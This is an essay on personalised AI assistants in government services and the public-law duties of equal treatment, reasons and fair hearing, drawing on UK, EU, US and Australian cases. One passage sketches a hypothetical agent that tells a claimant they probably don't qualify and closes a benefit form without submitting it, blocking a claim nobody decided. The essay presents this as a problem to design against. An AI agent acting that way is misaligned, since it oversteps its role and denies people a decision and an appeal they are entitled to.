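# Personalised AI Assistants in Government and the Duty of Equal Treatment

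## Government AI assistants and the legal duty to treat people equally

A personalised AI assistant gives answers or takes actions that depend on what it holds or infers about the person using it. Several governments now offer such assistants to the public or are testing them. Most answer questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. A few are agents, which also take steps themselves, such as filing a form or changing a record. Public law puts the state under duties here that a shop doesn't have. The state must treat people equally, which means treating like cases alike unless a lawful reason justifies a difference. Personalisation bears on this duty because it gives different people different answers. The state must also avoid acting arbitrarily, and it often has to give reasons.

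Suppose two people in England lose their jobs in the same week. They have the same savings, rent and work history, so the law entitles them to the same benefits. The first writes to a government assistant in fluent English, gives the dates and sums, and asks what to claim. The reply names the benefit, links to the form and warns that payment runs from the day of the claim. The second types one hesitant line about work having stopped and money being short. This person gets some tips on looking for work, claims five weeks later and loses five weeks' money. Their outcomes differed only because of how they wrote, although nobody refused the second claimant anything and everything the assistant told them both may have been true.

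### How an assistant produces an answer

Current assistants are built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. On its own, a model may produce last year's benefit rate, or an invented one, in confident prose, so agencies surround it with other software. The best documented case is GOV.UK Chat, the question-answering assistant that the Government Digital Service built for the British government's website. The service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains the design, and *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers the autumn 2025 pilot in more technical detail.

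GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. Before anyone asks a question, the team removes the types of document likely to contain personal data, along with material unsuited to a chatbot. It splits the remaining pages, about 100,000, at their headings into roughly 700,000 short passages. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

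The system first rejects any question in which it detects a telephone number, email address or card number. The language model then sorts the remaining questions by intent, such as greetings, requests for advice, and genuine questions that official guidance could answer. For a genuine question, the system turns the user's words into numbers too and fetches the passages closest in meaning, giving extra weight to current and authoritative documents. The model receives the question, the passages and the system prompt, which contains the agency's standing instructions. In GOV.UK Chat, these instructions tell the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. A language model then checks the draft answer for tone, quality and stray advice before the user sees it with links to the source pages. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. The system keeps questions and answers for 12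 months.

Some assistants have stored memory, which is text that the system saves from earlier visits and gives to the model again at the next one. Agents also have tools, which are functions the model can call to look up a record, submit a form or book an appointment. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes how this changes the user's role, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries and the system planning the steps.

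Information about the user can reach the assistant through the wording of the question, earlier messages in the conversation, stored memory and records that tools fetch. It can also come from the agency's own instructions, if these contain a profile of the user or a rule about some group. An agency worried about unequal answers can leave out memory, withhold access to records and give everybody the same instructions, but the wording of questions will still contain a lot of personal information. A user who mentions being 61, recently widowed and new to English has disclosed three personal facts that a search for phone numbers would miss. Even users who disclose nothing on purpose reveal a fair amount through their spelling and vocabulary.

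The Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), says that the system filters out any personal information users provide. The pattern check used in the pilot could not have done that. DSIT expected a later check to catch most personal data that appeared in an answer, but by then the model would already have used it. Removing all personal information would also be undesirable, because an answer about childcare is not much use if the system has deleted the child's age.

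A pilot on the GOV.UK website provides some direct evidence that phrasing can decide whether a person gets help. In the pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people phrased questions in ways the system couldn't answer with confidence, and in some cases they got no answer at all. The team responded by having the assistant ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. The assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. The team gave no breakdown by type of user, so the pilot doesn't show whether hesitant writers go unanswered more often than fluent ones, though it would hardly be surprising if they did.

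### What governments have in use

GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026, and the Government Digital Service launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. They were a small share of the app's registered users, whose number Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* put at 563,000. Users sign in with One Login, the government's single account, and opt in to the chat. The chat has no access to personal records, although some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who did. It doesn't attempt to give advice, and DSIT says it neither makes nor assists any decision. But DSIT describes the answers as personalised, because the model combines several pages of guidance to fit the circumstances the user types in. At launch the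 chat required a smartphone, though people without one could still use the ordinary website.

The employment assistant goes much further. The UK government announced it on 27 January 2026 in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, as an optional tool for jobseekers that the AI company Anthropic would help to build. Anthropic described an agent that gives tailored career advice, helps people into training and routes them to services according to their circumstances. It stores context between visits so that people don't have to start again each time. Users control what it keeps and can opt out whenever they like. That control is valuable for privacy but complicates equal treatment, because two people with the same facts can get different help if one of them cleared the memory or never understood what it was for.

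The pilot announced in January was expected later in the year. By 16 March it was already running and due to end soon, with an evaluation of accuracy and value to follow, according to the responsible minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). No results seem to have appeared. The government still has wider ambitions. Its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* set out a plan for agents that fill in forms and book appointments, as soon as 2027, and the Government Digital Service has been exploring how GOV.UK Chat might handle simple transactions.

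Ukraine's Diia.AI inspired the British team's work on this. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, describe Diia.AI as already carrying out government services through a chat interface. Abu Dhabi's TAMM is building conversational access to procedures that involve several agencies. Estonia is deploying Bürokratt, a digital assistant that builds on decades of work to let public databases exchange information. These systems differ in how they can affect a person's position. If GOV.UK Chat gives a wrong answer, the user is left to check the source page, but an agent's mistake may put a wrong form on file. Most countries are still much closer to having systems that answer questions than ones that act for users. Parazzoli and Monge cite a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries, which found that in every country AI systems could describe public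 services better than agents could reach them.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites the US federal government's 2025 inventory, in which agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI. Of these, 445, or about one in eight, were "high-impact", the official label for uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and these should worry a court. The inventory covers all kinds of AI, not just assistants, so the total doesn't indicate how many systems adapt to individual people.

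Other assistants serve officials rather than citizens. From September to December 2024, the British government tried out Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations, according to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). It also built Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings, and Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that ministers have closed both, partly because newer, widely available products had overtaken several of the pilots. Government engineers will start work in Liverpool in January 2027 on tools for young jobseekers and their advisers. The Cabinet Office promises in *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) that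 trained professionals will always make the decisions about a young person's support.

If an assistant adapts to the official who uses it, a claimant's treatment can come to depend on who handles the file. For example, if a caseworker is strict about late claims, an assistant that stores a record of their past edits may start to draft refusals, while the same software drafts more generous responses for a colleague. Claimants can at least see the answers from an assistant personalised to them, but they don't use the official's assistant, can't change its settings and probably don't know it exists.

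Parazzoli and Monge distinguish agents that governments deploy from agents that citizens deploy "onto" government, for instance by asking ChatGPT to complete an application. The state can't choose a citizen's model, inspect its instructions or test it beforehand. Parazzoli and Monge expect administrative capacity to go to whoever has the most effective agent. This may well become a serious inequality, but the duty of equal treatment binds the public body, not the private company whose chatbot filled in the form.

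### The duties that public law imposes

*The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture by UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025), separates the values of public law from its principles. Values are ideals such as fairness, consistency and transparency, and principles are the tests that courts apply and enforce. A government can therefore endorse consistency in its strategy documents while a claimant harmed by inconsistency has no principle to sue on.

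Under the principle of like treatment, two people whose cases match in every respect that the governing law makes relevant should get the same result, unless the authority has a lawful reason to treat them differently. The EU's Court of Justice adds that an authority must not treat different situations identically unless it can justify doing so.

Consistency means that an authority follows its published policy and decides cases as it decided similar ones before. English judges often praise it, but in *Gallaher* (2018), where a regulator had repaid one company's fine and refused to repay two others, the UK Supreme Court held that equal treatment is not a free-standing rule of English administrative law. The court instead asks whether the difference in treatment was irrational or otherwise unlawful. Sales counts consistency among the benefits of automation, because software can check each decision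 against all the earlier ones, which no official in a mass benefits system can do. That is right for ordinary software that applies coded rules, but much less obviously so for a language model, whose answer can change with the phrasing of the question.

A duty to give reasons requires the authority to explain its decision to people in enough detail for them to judge whether to challenge it. Reasons also give a court something to review. Caputo argues that American administrative law came to rely on records, reasons and disclosure because generalist judges could not redo the work of expert agencies. Sales warns that if officials can't interpret what automated software did, they may be unable to explain the decision to the claimant or defend it before a judge.

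A fair hearing means that people learn what the authority is relying on and can answer it before someone impartial. A letter with a chance to reply is often enough, without going to a courtroom. Sales draws on Lord Reed's explanation in *Osborne v Parole Board* (2013) that people see themselves as responsible agents and should be able to take part in decisions about them. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments.

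To be non-arbitrary, a decision must rest on lawful and rational grounds and on relevant facts. The English case of *Johnson* (2020), which Sales discusses, concerned Universal Credit, a benefit that falls as a claimant's monthly earnings rise. To keep the calculation simple enough to automate, the regulations counted whatever pay arrived within each monthly period. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, some employers paid on a different day, so claimants could receive two salaries in one period and their benefit dropped sharply. The government defended the rule by pointing to the millions of awards that its computers had to calculate. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable decision-maker could justify it. The software had applied the same rule to everybody, so *Johnson* shows that uniform treatment can still be irrational.

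| Duty | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like treatment | Fourteenth Amendment for the states, Fifth for the federal government | Equality Act 2010; article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, through the Human Rights Act 1998 | Charter of Fundamental Rights, articles 20 and 21 |
| Consistency | Administrative Procedure Act: agencies must explain departures from their own practice | Common law, mainly through rationality and legitimate expectations | General principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectations |
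| Reasons | Administrative Procedure Act, section 555(e), for many refusals; due process | No general duty; common-law fairness and particular statutes | Charter, article 41; article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU |
| Fair hearing | Due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments | Common-law fairness; article 6 of the Convention | Charter, article 41; rights of defence |
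| Non-arbitrariness | Administrative Procedure Act, section 706 | Common-law review for irrationality | General principles, including proportionality |

These sources differ considerably in strength. The American constitutional guarantees override statutes, but courts require only a rational basis for most distinctions between people and reserve close scrutiny for grounds such as race and sex. The Administrative Procedure Act is an ordinary statute that Congress can amend, and it covers only federal agencies. The states run much of American welfare administration and have their own procedure acts. In England, Parliament can override any of the duties by clear words, and the courts cannot strike down an Act, though they do quash decisions and regulations. The EU Charter is the strongest of the texts on paper because it ranks with the treaties and prevails over conflicting national law. However,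 it binds member states only when they implement EU law, and article 41 is addressed to the EU's own institutions, so a claimant dealing with a national office has to rely on general principles that the Court of Justice has developed alongside it. In a dispute over a purely domestic benefit, the claimant has to rely on the national constitution.

None of this law was written with chatbots in mind, and governments disagree about how much to add. Sales contrasts the UK, Canada and Singapore, which rely mainly on guidance and existing law, with the EU and its AI Act. Guidance is flexible but unenforceable, and Sales points out that departments under pressure to save money may not follow it. The AI Act is binding. It treats systems that control access to public benefits as high-risk and places most of the obligations on the developer. After Sales's lecture, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in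 force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection law has separate rules for solely automated decisions. Sales thinks that no single mechanism is sufficient and expects judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, to fill many of the gaps in countries without an equivalent of the AI Act.

The *Bridges* case (2020) gives that prediction some support. South Wales Police had scanned crowds with facial recognition software. The lower court saw no evidence that the software discriminated and concluded that the police had nothing further to do. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because public authorities have a continuing duty under the Equality Act to enquire into possible discrimination, and the police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable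 racial bias. An agency that bought in a language model and made no enquiries could hardly claim to be in a better position. Still, in both *Bridges* and *Johnson*, which concerned a payment formula, the court had an identifiable act of the state to examine.

A court would have much less to work with in the case of the two jobseekers. A judge who reviewed the second claimant's award would find that it was correctly calculated from the date of the claim. The harm came from the assistant's answer five weeks earlier. That answer did not refuse the claimant anything, so it is doubtful that the agency owed them reasons or a hearing. *Bridges* might help if the claimant could show that the agency never checked how its assistant responds to people who write poor English. But the claimant would first have to discover that someone else in the same circumstances got a better answer.

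## Deciding whether the assistant advises, recommends or decides

Most public law duties did not apply to the answer that cost the second jobseeker five weeks' money, because it was not a decision. An agency planning an assistant therefore needs to settle early what legal effect each kind of output will have. That effect depends on what happens to the person after the output and how much an official really does in between, not on whether the agency calls the system an "adviser".

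### A scale of outputs

The table lists kinds of output from the weakest legal effect to the strongest, with the duties an English public body would owe for each. The duties in one row also apply to every row below it.

| Output | Example | Duties that attach |
|---|---|---|
| General information | An explanation of when Universal Credit payments start | No discrimination in providing the service; adjustments for disabled users; a continuing duty to consider effects on equality |
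| Tailored advice | "You should claim today, because payment runs from the day of the claim" | Data protection duties, where the system uses personal data |
| Selection for review | A model puts one claim on a list for checking | Lawful and rational grounds for selection; usually no hearing or reasons yet |
| Recommendation | A screen proposes that an official refuse a claim | The official must use independent judgement and make adequate inquiries |
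| Decision | The agency stops a payment | A fair hearing; reasons, where the law requires them; extra safeguards if the decision is significant and solely automated |

The Equality Act 2010 applies to a public body's services as well as its decisions, so it applies whether the assistant advises, recommends or decides. The duties that help an individual most, to give a hearing and reasons, apply only when the assistant decides.

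Real assistants don't fit into a single category. GOV.UK Chat is near the border between general information and tailored advice, because it fits its answers to the user's circumstances. The employment assistant goes further, because it routes people to services. If a jobseeker can reach a training course only through the assistant's referral, not referring them has the same effect as refusing them access.

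An agent can move from advising to deciding within a single conversation. Suppose someone asks about a carer's benefit, and the agent explains the rules, says that the person probably doesn't qualify and closes the form without submitting it. Nobody with the power to decide the claim ever sees it, and the person gets no refusal letter to appeal against. An agency can avoid this fairly easily by letting people submit a claim whatever the agent has told them about their chances.

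When an output goes to an official, a useful check is what would happen to the claimant if the official did nothing. If the claimant's payment would stop anyway, the system is deciding. If nothing would change until the official acts, the output may be only a recommendation, but that depends on whether the official gives the output any thought.

### Solely automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is the best-known attempt to separate automated advice from automated decisions. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. European data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, so people are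 protected without having to invoke it. They also insist that human involvement be more than "a token review", so a decision is still solely automated if the official approves every score.

The prohibition on solely automated decisions has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. A benefits agency will normally need legal authorisation. Consent is a weak basis when the agency asking for it controls the money a claimant needs for rent. Decisions that use health data or other especially sensitive information require explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

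The Court of Justice extended Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, even though it could explain the score and the bank, which formally made the decision, couldn't.

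Government has many similar arrangements. A central department or contractor may run a model and send its scores to local offices, where officials sign the letters. After *SCHUFA*, calling the score "decision support" in the contract won't keep it outside Article 22. The court didn't say how strongly the recipient must rely on the score, but in that case a poor score led the bank to refuse almost every time. An agency would have a decent argument that its officials decide for themselves if they depart from the recommendation in a third of cases, but a poor one if they do so once in 200 cases.

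### The British replacement

The UK has moved away from prohibiting automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which are set out in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*. An agency may now use a machine to make significant decisions if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. The parallel rules for the police cover only adverse effects, but Article 22A also covers favourable ones, so an automatic award of benefit counts as much as an automatic refusal. This matters where software approves easy claims at once and leaves the others in a queue for officials.

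Article 22C requires the agency to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data such as health records. The agency can make such a decision only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Many disability and incapacity benefits depend on health records, so the restriction covers much of the welfare system.

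Much then depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful". Article 22A requires only that anyone judging this consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A government could therefore declare fairly limited review sufficient. The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose processing is not entirely automated if a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. In a benefits office, giving staff a way to reject decisions should not be enough if they never use it.

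The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been trying to define the phrase. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), updated in draft on 31 March, covers the new articles and will feed into a statutory code of practice. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ICO also proposes a broad meaning for "decision". There is good reason to check how a tool is used rather than rely on its label. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently. Caseworkers under pressure to clear a backlog probably behave much like recruiters.

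The British scheme also drops all four Article 22C safeguards once an official is meaningfully involved, even when AI materially influenced the outcome. An agency can therefore avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. It would be wiser to offer the same safeguards whenever an AI recommendation contributes to an adverse decision. Most overlap with what common-law fairness would require of a serious decision anyway, and the agency would no longer have to argue about how meaningful an official's involvement was.

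### When a computer-generated letter is not a decision

Australian law has produced almost the reverse problem. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax official entered details into a template system, which generated a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. The taxpayer borrowed money and paid. The tax office then said that the interest was still due, because the official had never decided to waive it and had not seen the letter before it went out.

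The Full Federal Court accepted this by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion nobody had reached, so there was no decision and the tax office was not bound. Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that automated systems were already challenging the expectation that a human mind lies behind each official outcome. Kerr thought the law should look at the circumstances in which an agency communicates an outcome, and that a reasonable recipient of this letter would have taken it as a decision.

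The dissent in *Pintarich* seems a much better guide for AI assistants than the majority opinion. European law gives people extra protection when no human mind is involved in a decision, but on the majority's reasoning, the absence of a human mind can mean that there is no decision at all. An agency might then disown a favourable letter, and someone who received an unfavourable one might struggle to find a decision for a court to review. Equal treatment also suffers, because two people with identical letters would have different rights if an official had thought about only one of the letters.

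The damage is limited because *Pintarich* depended on unusual facts, and because some Australian statutes, including the one governing social security administration, treat a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. Other agencies can adopt the same approach. Before an assistant sends anything that looks like a decision, legislation or published policy should commit the agency to honouring it.

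### What an official must find out before signing

Most agencies will avoid these difficulties by having an official approve the output. In English law this triggers the duty to inquire, which comes from *Tameside* (1977). In that case, a local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary considered this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

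The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was behaving unreasonably, and an imperfect selection process was not enough to show that. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could carry out a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

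Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the same duty applies to the use of AI. Where a recommendation materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The amount of inquiry needed would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the machine. Because the duty applies when a human is involved, it would cover some of the decisions that Article 22C does not.

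The argument is persuasive but incomplete. An official who refuses a claim because the assistant recommended refusal, without knowing whether its recommendations are right nine times in ten or only five, has not obtained the information needed to decide. But a caseworker with a full caseload can't audit a language model, so in practice the agency would have to inquire into the system's accuracy and tell its officials what it found, including the kinds of case the system handles badly.

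The trouble is that courts require little inquiry from public bodies. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide what to investigate and how far. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, the missing information must be so central that its absence makes the decision irrational. *Balajigari* (2019) helps claimants a little, because the Court of Appeal said that wide discretion makes it more important for a decision-maker to have the relevant information.

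Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of *Administrative Law*, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI. Craig wants a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can already meet this concern, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central, and a decision made without that information may be irrational.

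They would probably agree about an agency that had checked nothing. Their disagreement matters more when an agency has made some checks, but not enough. For example, a vendor might report 95% accuracy overall, and the agency might accept the figure without asking how the system performs on claims written in poor English. A court applying *Plantagenet Alliance* might well say that the agency had made some inquiry and was free to decide whether to go further. Craig's approach would give the claimant a better chance. Under Huq's, the claimant would have to persuade a judge that the missing breakdown was central.

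Claimants already have a stronger argument when the bias concerns a protected characteristic, because under *Bridges* the agency must look for possible bias and the claimant doesn't have to prove any. Poor spelling is not a protected characteristic, so someone who gets a worse recommendation because of it must either connect it to disability or race, or fall back on *Tameside*.

### The click-screen in *Roberts*

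The best English example of an official signing what the computer proposes does not involve AI. Nathan Roberts was in dispute with a housing association over repairs. In March 2024, without asking Roberts first, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began paying the £460 rent element of Roberts's Universal Credit directly to the landlord and deducting another £44 for alleged arrears.

The regulations allow direct payment to landlords only if it appears necessary to protect the interests of the claimant or certain family members. Mr Justice Fordham stressed in *Roberts* (January 2025) that this was no "handy rent-collection mechanism" for landlords. But the department's internal guidance treated social landlords as "trusted partners" whose requests officials could grant "without further investigation". The High Court's *Shakoor v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions* (2026), a later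 case on the same practice, sets out these passages of Fordham's judgment. A landlord only had to supply information that met the criteria, for example that two months' rent was owing, and officials processed the request on a "click-screen".

A human official made the decision and, on paper, had discretion. But the news report *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful* says Fordham found a "real possibility" that the computer was directing officials to approve requests whether or not approval served the tenant. Because officials heard only the landlord's side, they could unknowingly remove the only leverage of a tenant who was withholding rent because of disrepair.

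The department relied on tenants being able to ask for reconsideration afterwards. Nearly Legal's *No deductions without prior warning* (2025), a note by housing lawyers, puts the wait at around 50 days or more. The department took three months to reject Roberts's request, then reversed the decision a few days later when it learned of the legal action. Meanwhile, the money had gone to the landlord each month. Tenants of private landlords, unlike those of social landlords, also got a limited period to object before direct payment of rent began, a difference with no obvious connection to tenants' interests.

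Fordham declared that the department could not lawfully tell its decision-makers that they need not hear from claimants before paying their landlords. Roberts won on procedural fairness, and in English law the court judges for itself whether a procedure was fair. A claimant who had no chance to answer an AI recommendation can therefore challenge the decision without having to prove irrationality, the threshold that makes *Tameside* so hard to use. Claimants must be heard before the decision takes effect, at least where later correction is as slow as it was here.

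*Roberts* also supports examining the screen that officials use. Roberts's solicitor, Emma Varley of Bindmans, said the program was in effect a policy because an official was very unlikely to set it aside and contact the claimant. With an AI assistant, the pressure will usually be less explicit. The guidance won't include the words "without further investigation", but an official may be able to accept a recommendation by pressing one button and have to complete three forms to reject it. A court that followed Fordham's reasoning could treat this design as evidence of how the agency decides in practice.

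*Shakoor* shows the practice from the claimant's side. Debbie Jane Shakoor denied having rent arrears and asked the department for a decision she could challenge. One member of staff suggested by phone that the council perhaps made such requests for most of its tenants, to "cut out the middleman". The department later conceded that its original May 2024 decision was unlawful because it had not sought Shakoor's views or given substantive reasons. By then it had reconsidered the case and reached the same result, and it argued that the legal challenge had become academic. Its revised guidance of December 2025 gives claimants 14 days to object and requires a department official to make the decision.

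### Choosing whom to check

Selection for review seems harmless because it doesn't change the person's entitlement. This appeals to agencies, and both Michigan and the DWP have started using it this year.

Michigan's health and human services department uses an AI case reader for food assistance under the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The department previously reviewed only a small number of cases manually. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool, built on Google's Vertex AI platform, can scan every case before payment and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error. The tool flags discrepancies, and eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions. Applicants are told that the department may verify their information through data matching and review.

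In the table's terms the tool selects cases for review, but its flag may become a recommendation once a worker opens the file and sees the suspected error. Michigan also has a financial reason to choose carefully which errors the tool targets, because a new federal law makes states bear part of the cost of food assistance according to their payment error rates. Wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count as an error in that measure, so a state that tunes its case reader to it will have no financial reason to look for people it has wrongly turned away. Even among payment errors, the choice of target affects who faces scrutiny. The department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that one- and two-person households produce the largest number of errors, while bigger households produce the largest errors in dollars.

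Knezek also spoke of targeting the cases "most likely for fraud", which is different from error. Michigan has confused the two before. From 2013 its unemployment system, MiDAS, treated any discrepancy in the data as fraud, however minor, and its method of averaging people's income over time created discrepancies. The state accused more than 40,000 people in two years. Its auditor general later reviewed 22,000 cases that the system had marked as fraudulent and found that 93% involved no fraud. That figure doesn't estimate the accuracy of the new case reader, which is a different kind of software and leaves the decision to staff, but it does show that a flag can lead to a false accusation.

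Even a reasonably good fraud detector produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. If 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants will flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones. About 86% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. Equal treatment depends heavily on who those 9,800 people are. A model trained on earlier reviews that concentrated on particular neighbourhoods or types of household will tend to send reviewers back to them.

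In Britain, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, and that a case at risk of being incorrect may involve underpayment as well as overpayment or fraud.

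On 9 October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, with outcomes broken down by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied on 22 October that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no breakdown. The reply is consistent with the trial, since a case review is not a fraud investigation, but a review can uncover suspected fraud. If the department defines the model's role by its immediate next step, it can leave the later consequences out of its equality figures.

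Being selected for review can be a serious harm in itself. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of "Jane", a 64-year-old claimant with a history of suicidal thoughts. One review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025. The department began another less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It began a third in November 2026, after her doctor had warned it that she was a suicide risk. A complaints body twice upheld her complaints, and the department has now told her that there will be no more reviews. Nothing in the account suggests that AI selected her claim. But if a model ranks claims by risk without taking past reviews into account, the same people may repeatedly rank highest.

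Agencies ought to give more legal attention than they usually do to how a model selects claimants for review. They could cap how often anyone is reviewed, and choose some cases at random to have a fair sample to compare with the model's selections. They should also record which claimants the model selected and what the reviewer found, including the many cases where the reviewer found nothing.

### Whether human review makes treatment more equal

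Governments tend to present the official at the end of the process as the guarantee of fairness. That official often does ensure a fair hearing, since a claimant needs someone who can listen and change the result. It is much less clear that the official ensures equal treatment, because officials differ from one another to a degree that would be unacceptable in software.

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed American asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. They compared judges in the same court who heard applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences in the cases can't plausibly explain much of that gap. Welfare offices have the same problem in a milder form. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage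 Work?*, used the near-random assignment of American disability claims to examiners to estimate that, for about 23% of applicants, receiving benefits depended on which examiner got the file.

Officials may also simply follow the software's output. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Software that reduces a person's prospects of work to three categories is unlikely to be right nearly all the time, so staff were probably deferring to it. The same could happen with the British employment assistant.

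Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled experiments on decision-support software, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The evidence from public officials is less clear. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants didn't follow an algorithm more readily than they followed a human expert. This is evidence against a special tendency to defer to machines, but it isn't very reassuring, because people can also defer too much to experts. In one of the other experiments, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whatever its source. The civil servants didn't show this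 pattern, perhaps because a national scandal over discriminatory childcare-benefit investigations had just made them alert to it.

There is some evidence that human review can reduce racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, but with the workers' decisions the disparity was 9%. The workers looked at the whole report and made allowance for things they knew the algorithm handled badly. They had information it lacked and felt free to disagree with it. An official who sees only a score and an "approve" button has neither that information nor that freedom.

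These findings pull in different directions because they concern different inequalities. Review can correct an error that the machine makes about a whole group, but it also lets in the differences between officials. A little arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that, working alone, a strict official would refuse 40% of late claims and a lenient one 20%. Both now see the same recommendations and adopt them without thought in a share *d* of cases, deciding the rest as before. If the software recommends refusal at rate *r*, an official whose own rate is *p* will refuse at the rate

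*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *p*.

The difference between the two officials is then (1 − *d*) × 20 percentage points. If they defer in 80% of cases, it shrinks from 20 points to 4. Deference makes officials' decisions more alike, but this helps equal treatment only in the sense that everybody gets the same recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong for people with irregular earnings, it will be wrong for nearly all of them, in every office. An agency can't have full independence and full consistency from the same reviewers, so it should decide which errors it wants them to catch and give them the information to do it.

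### Assistants that adapt to the official

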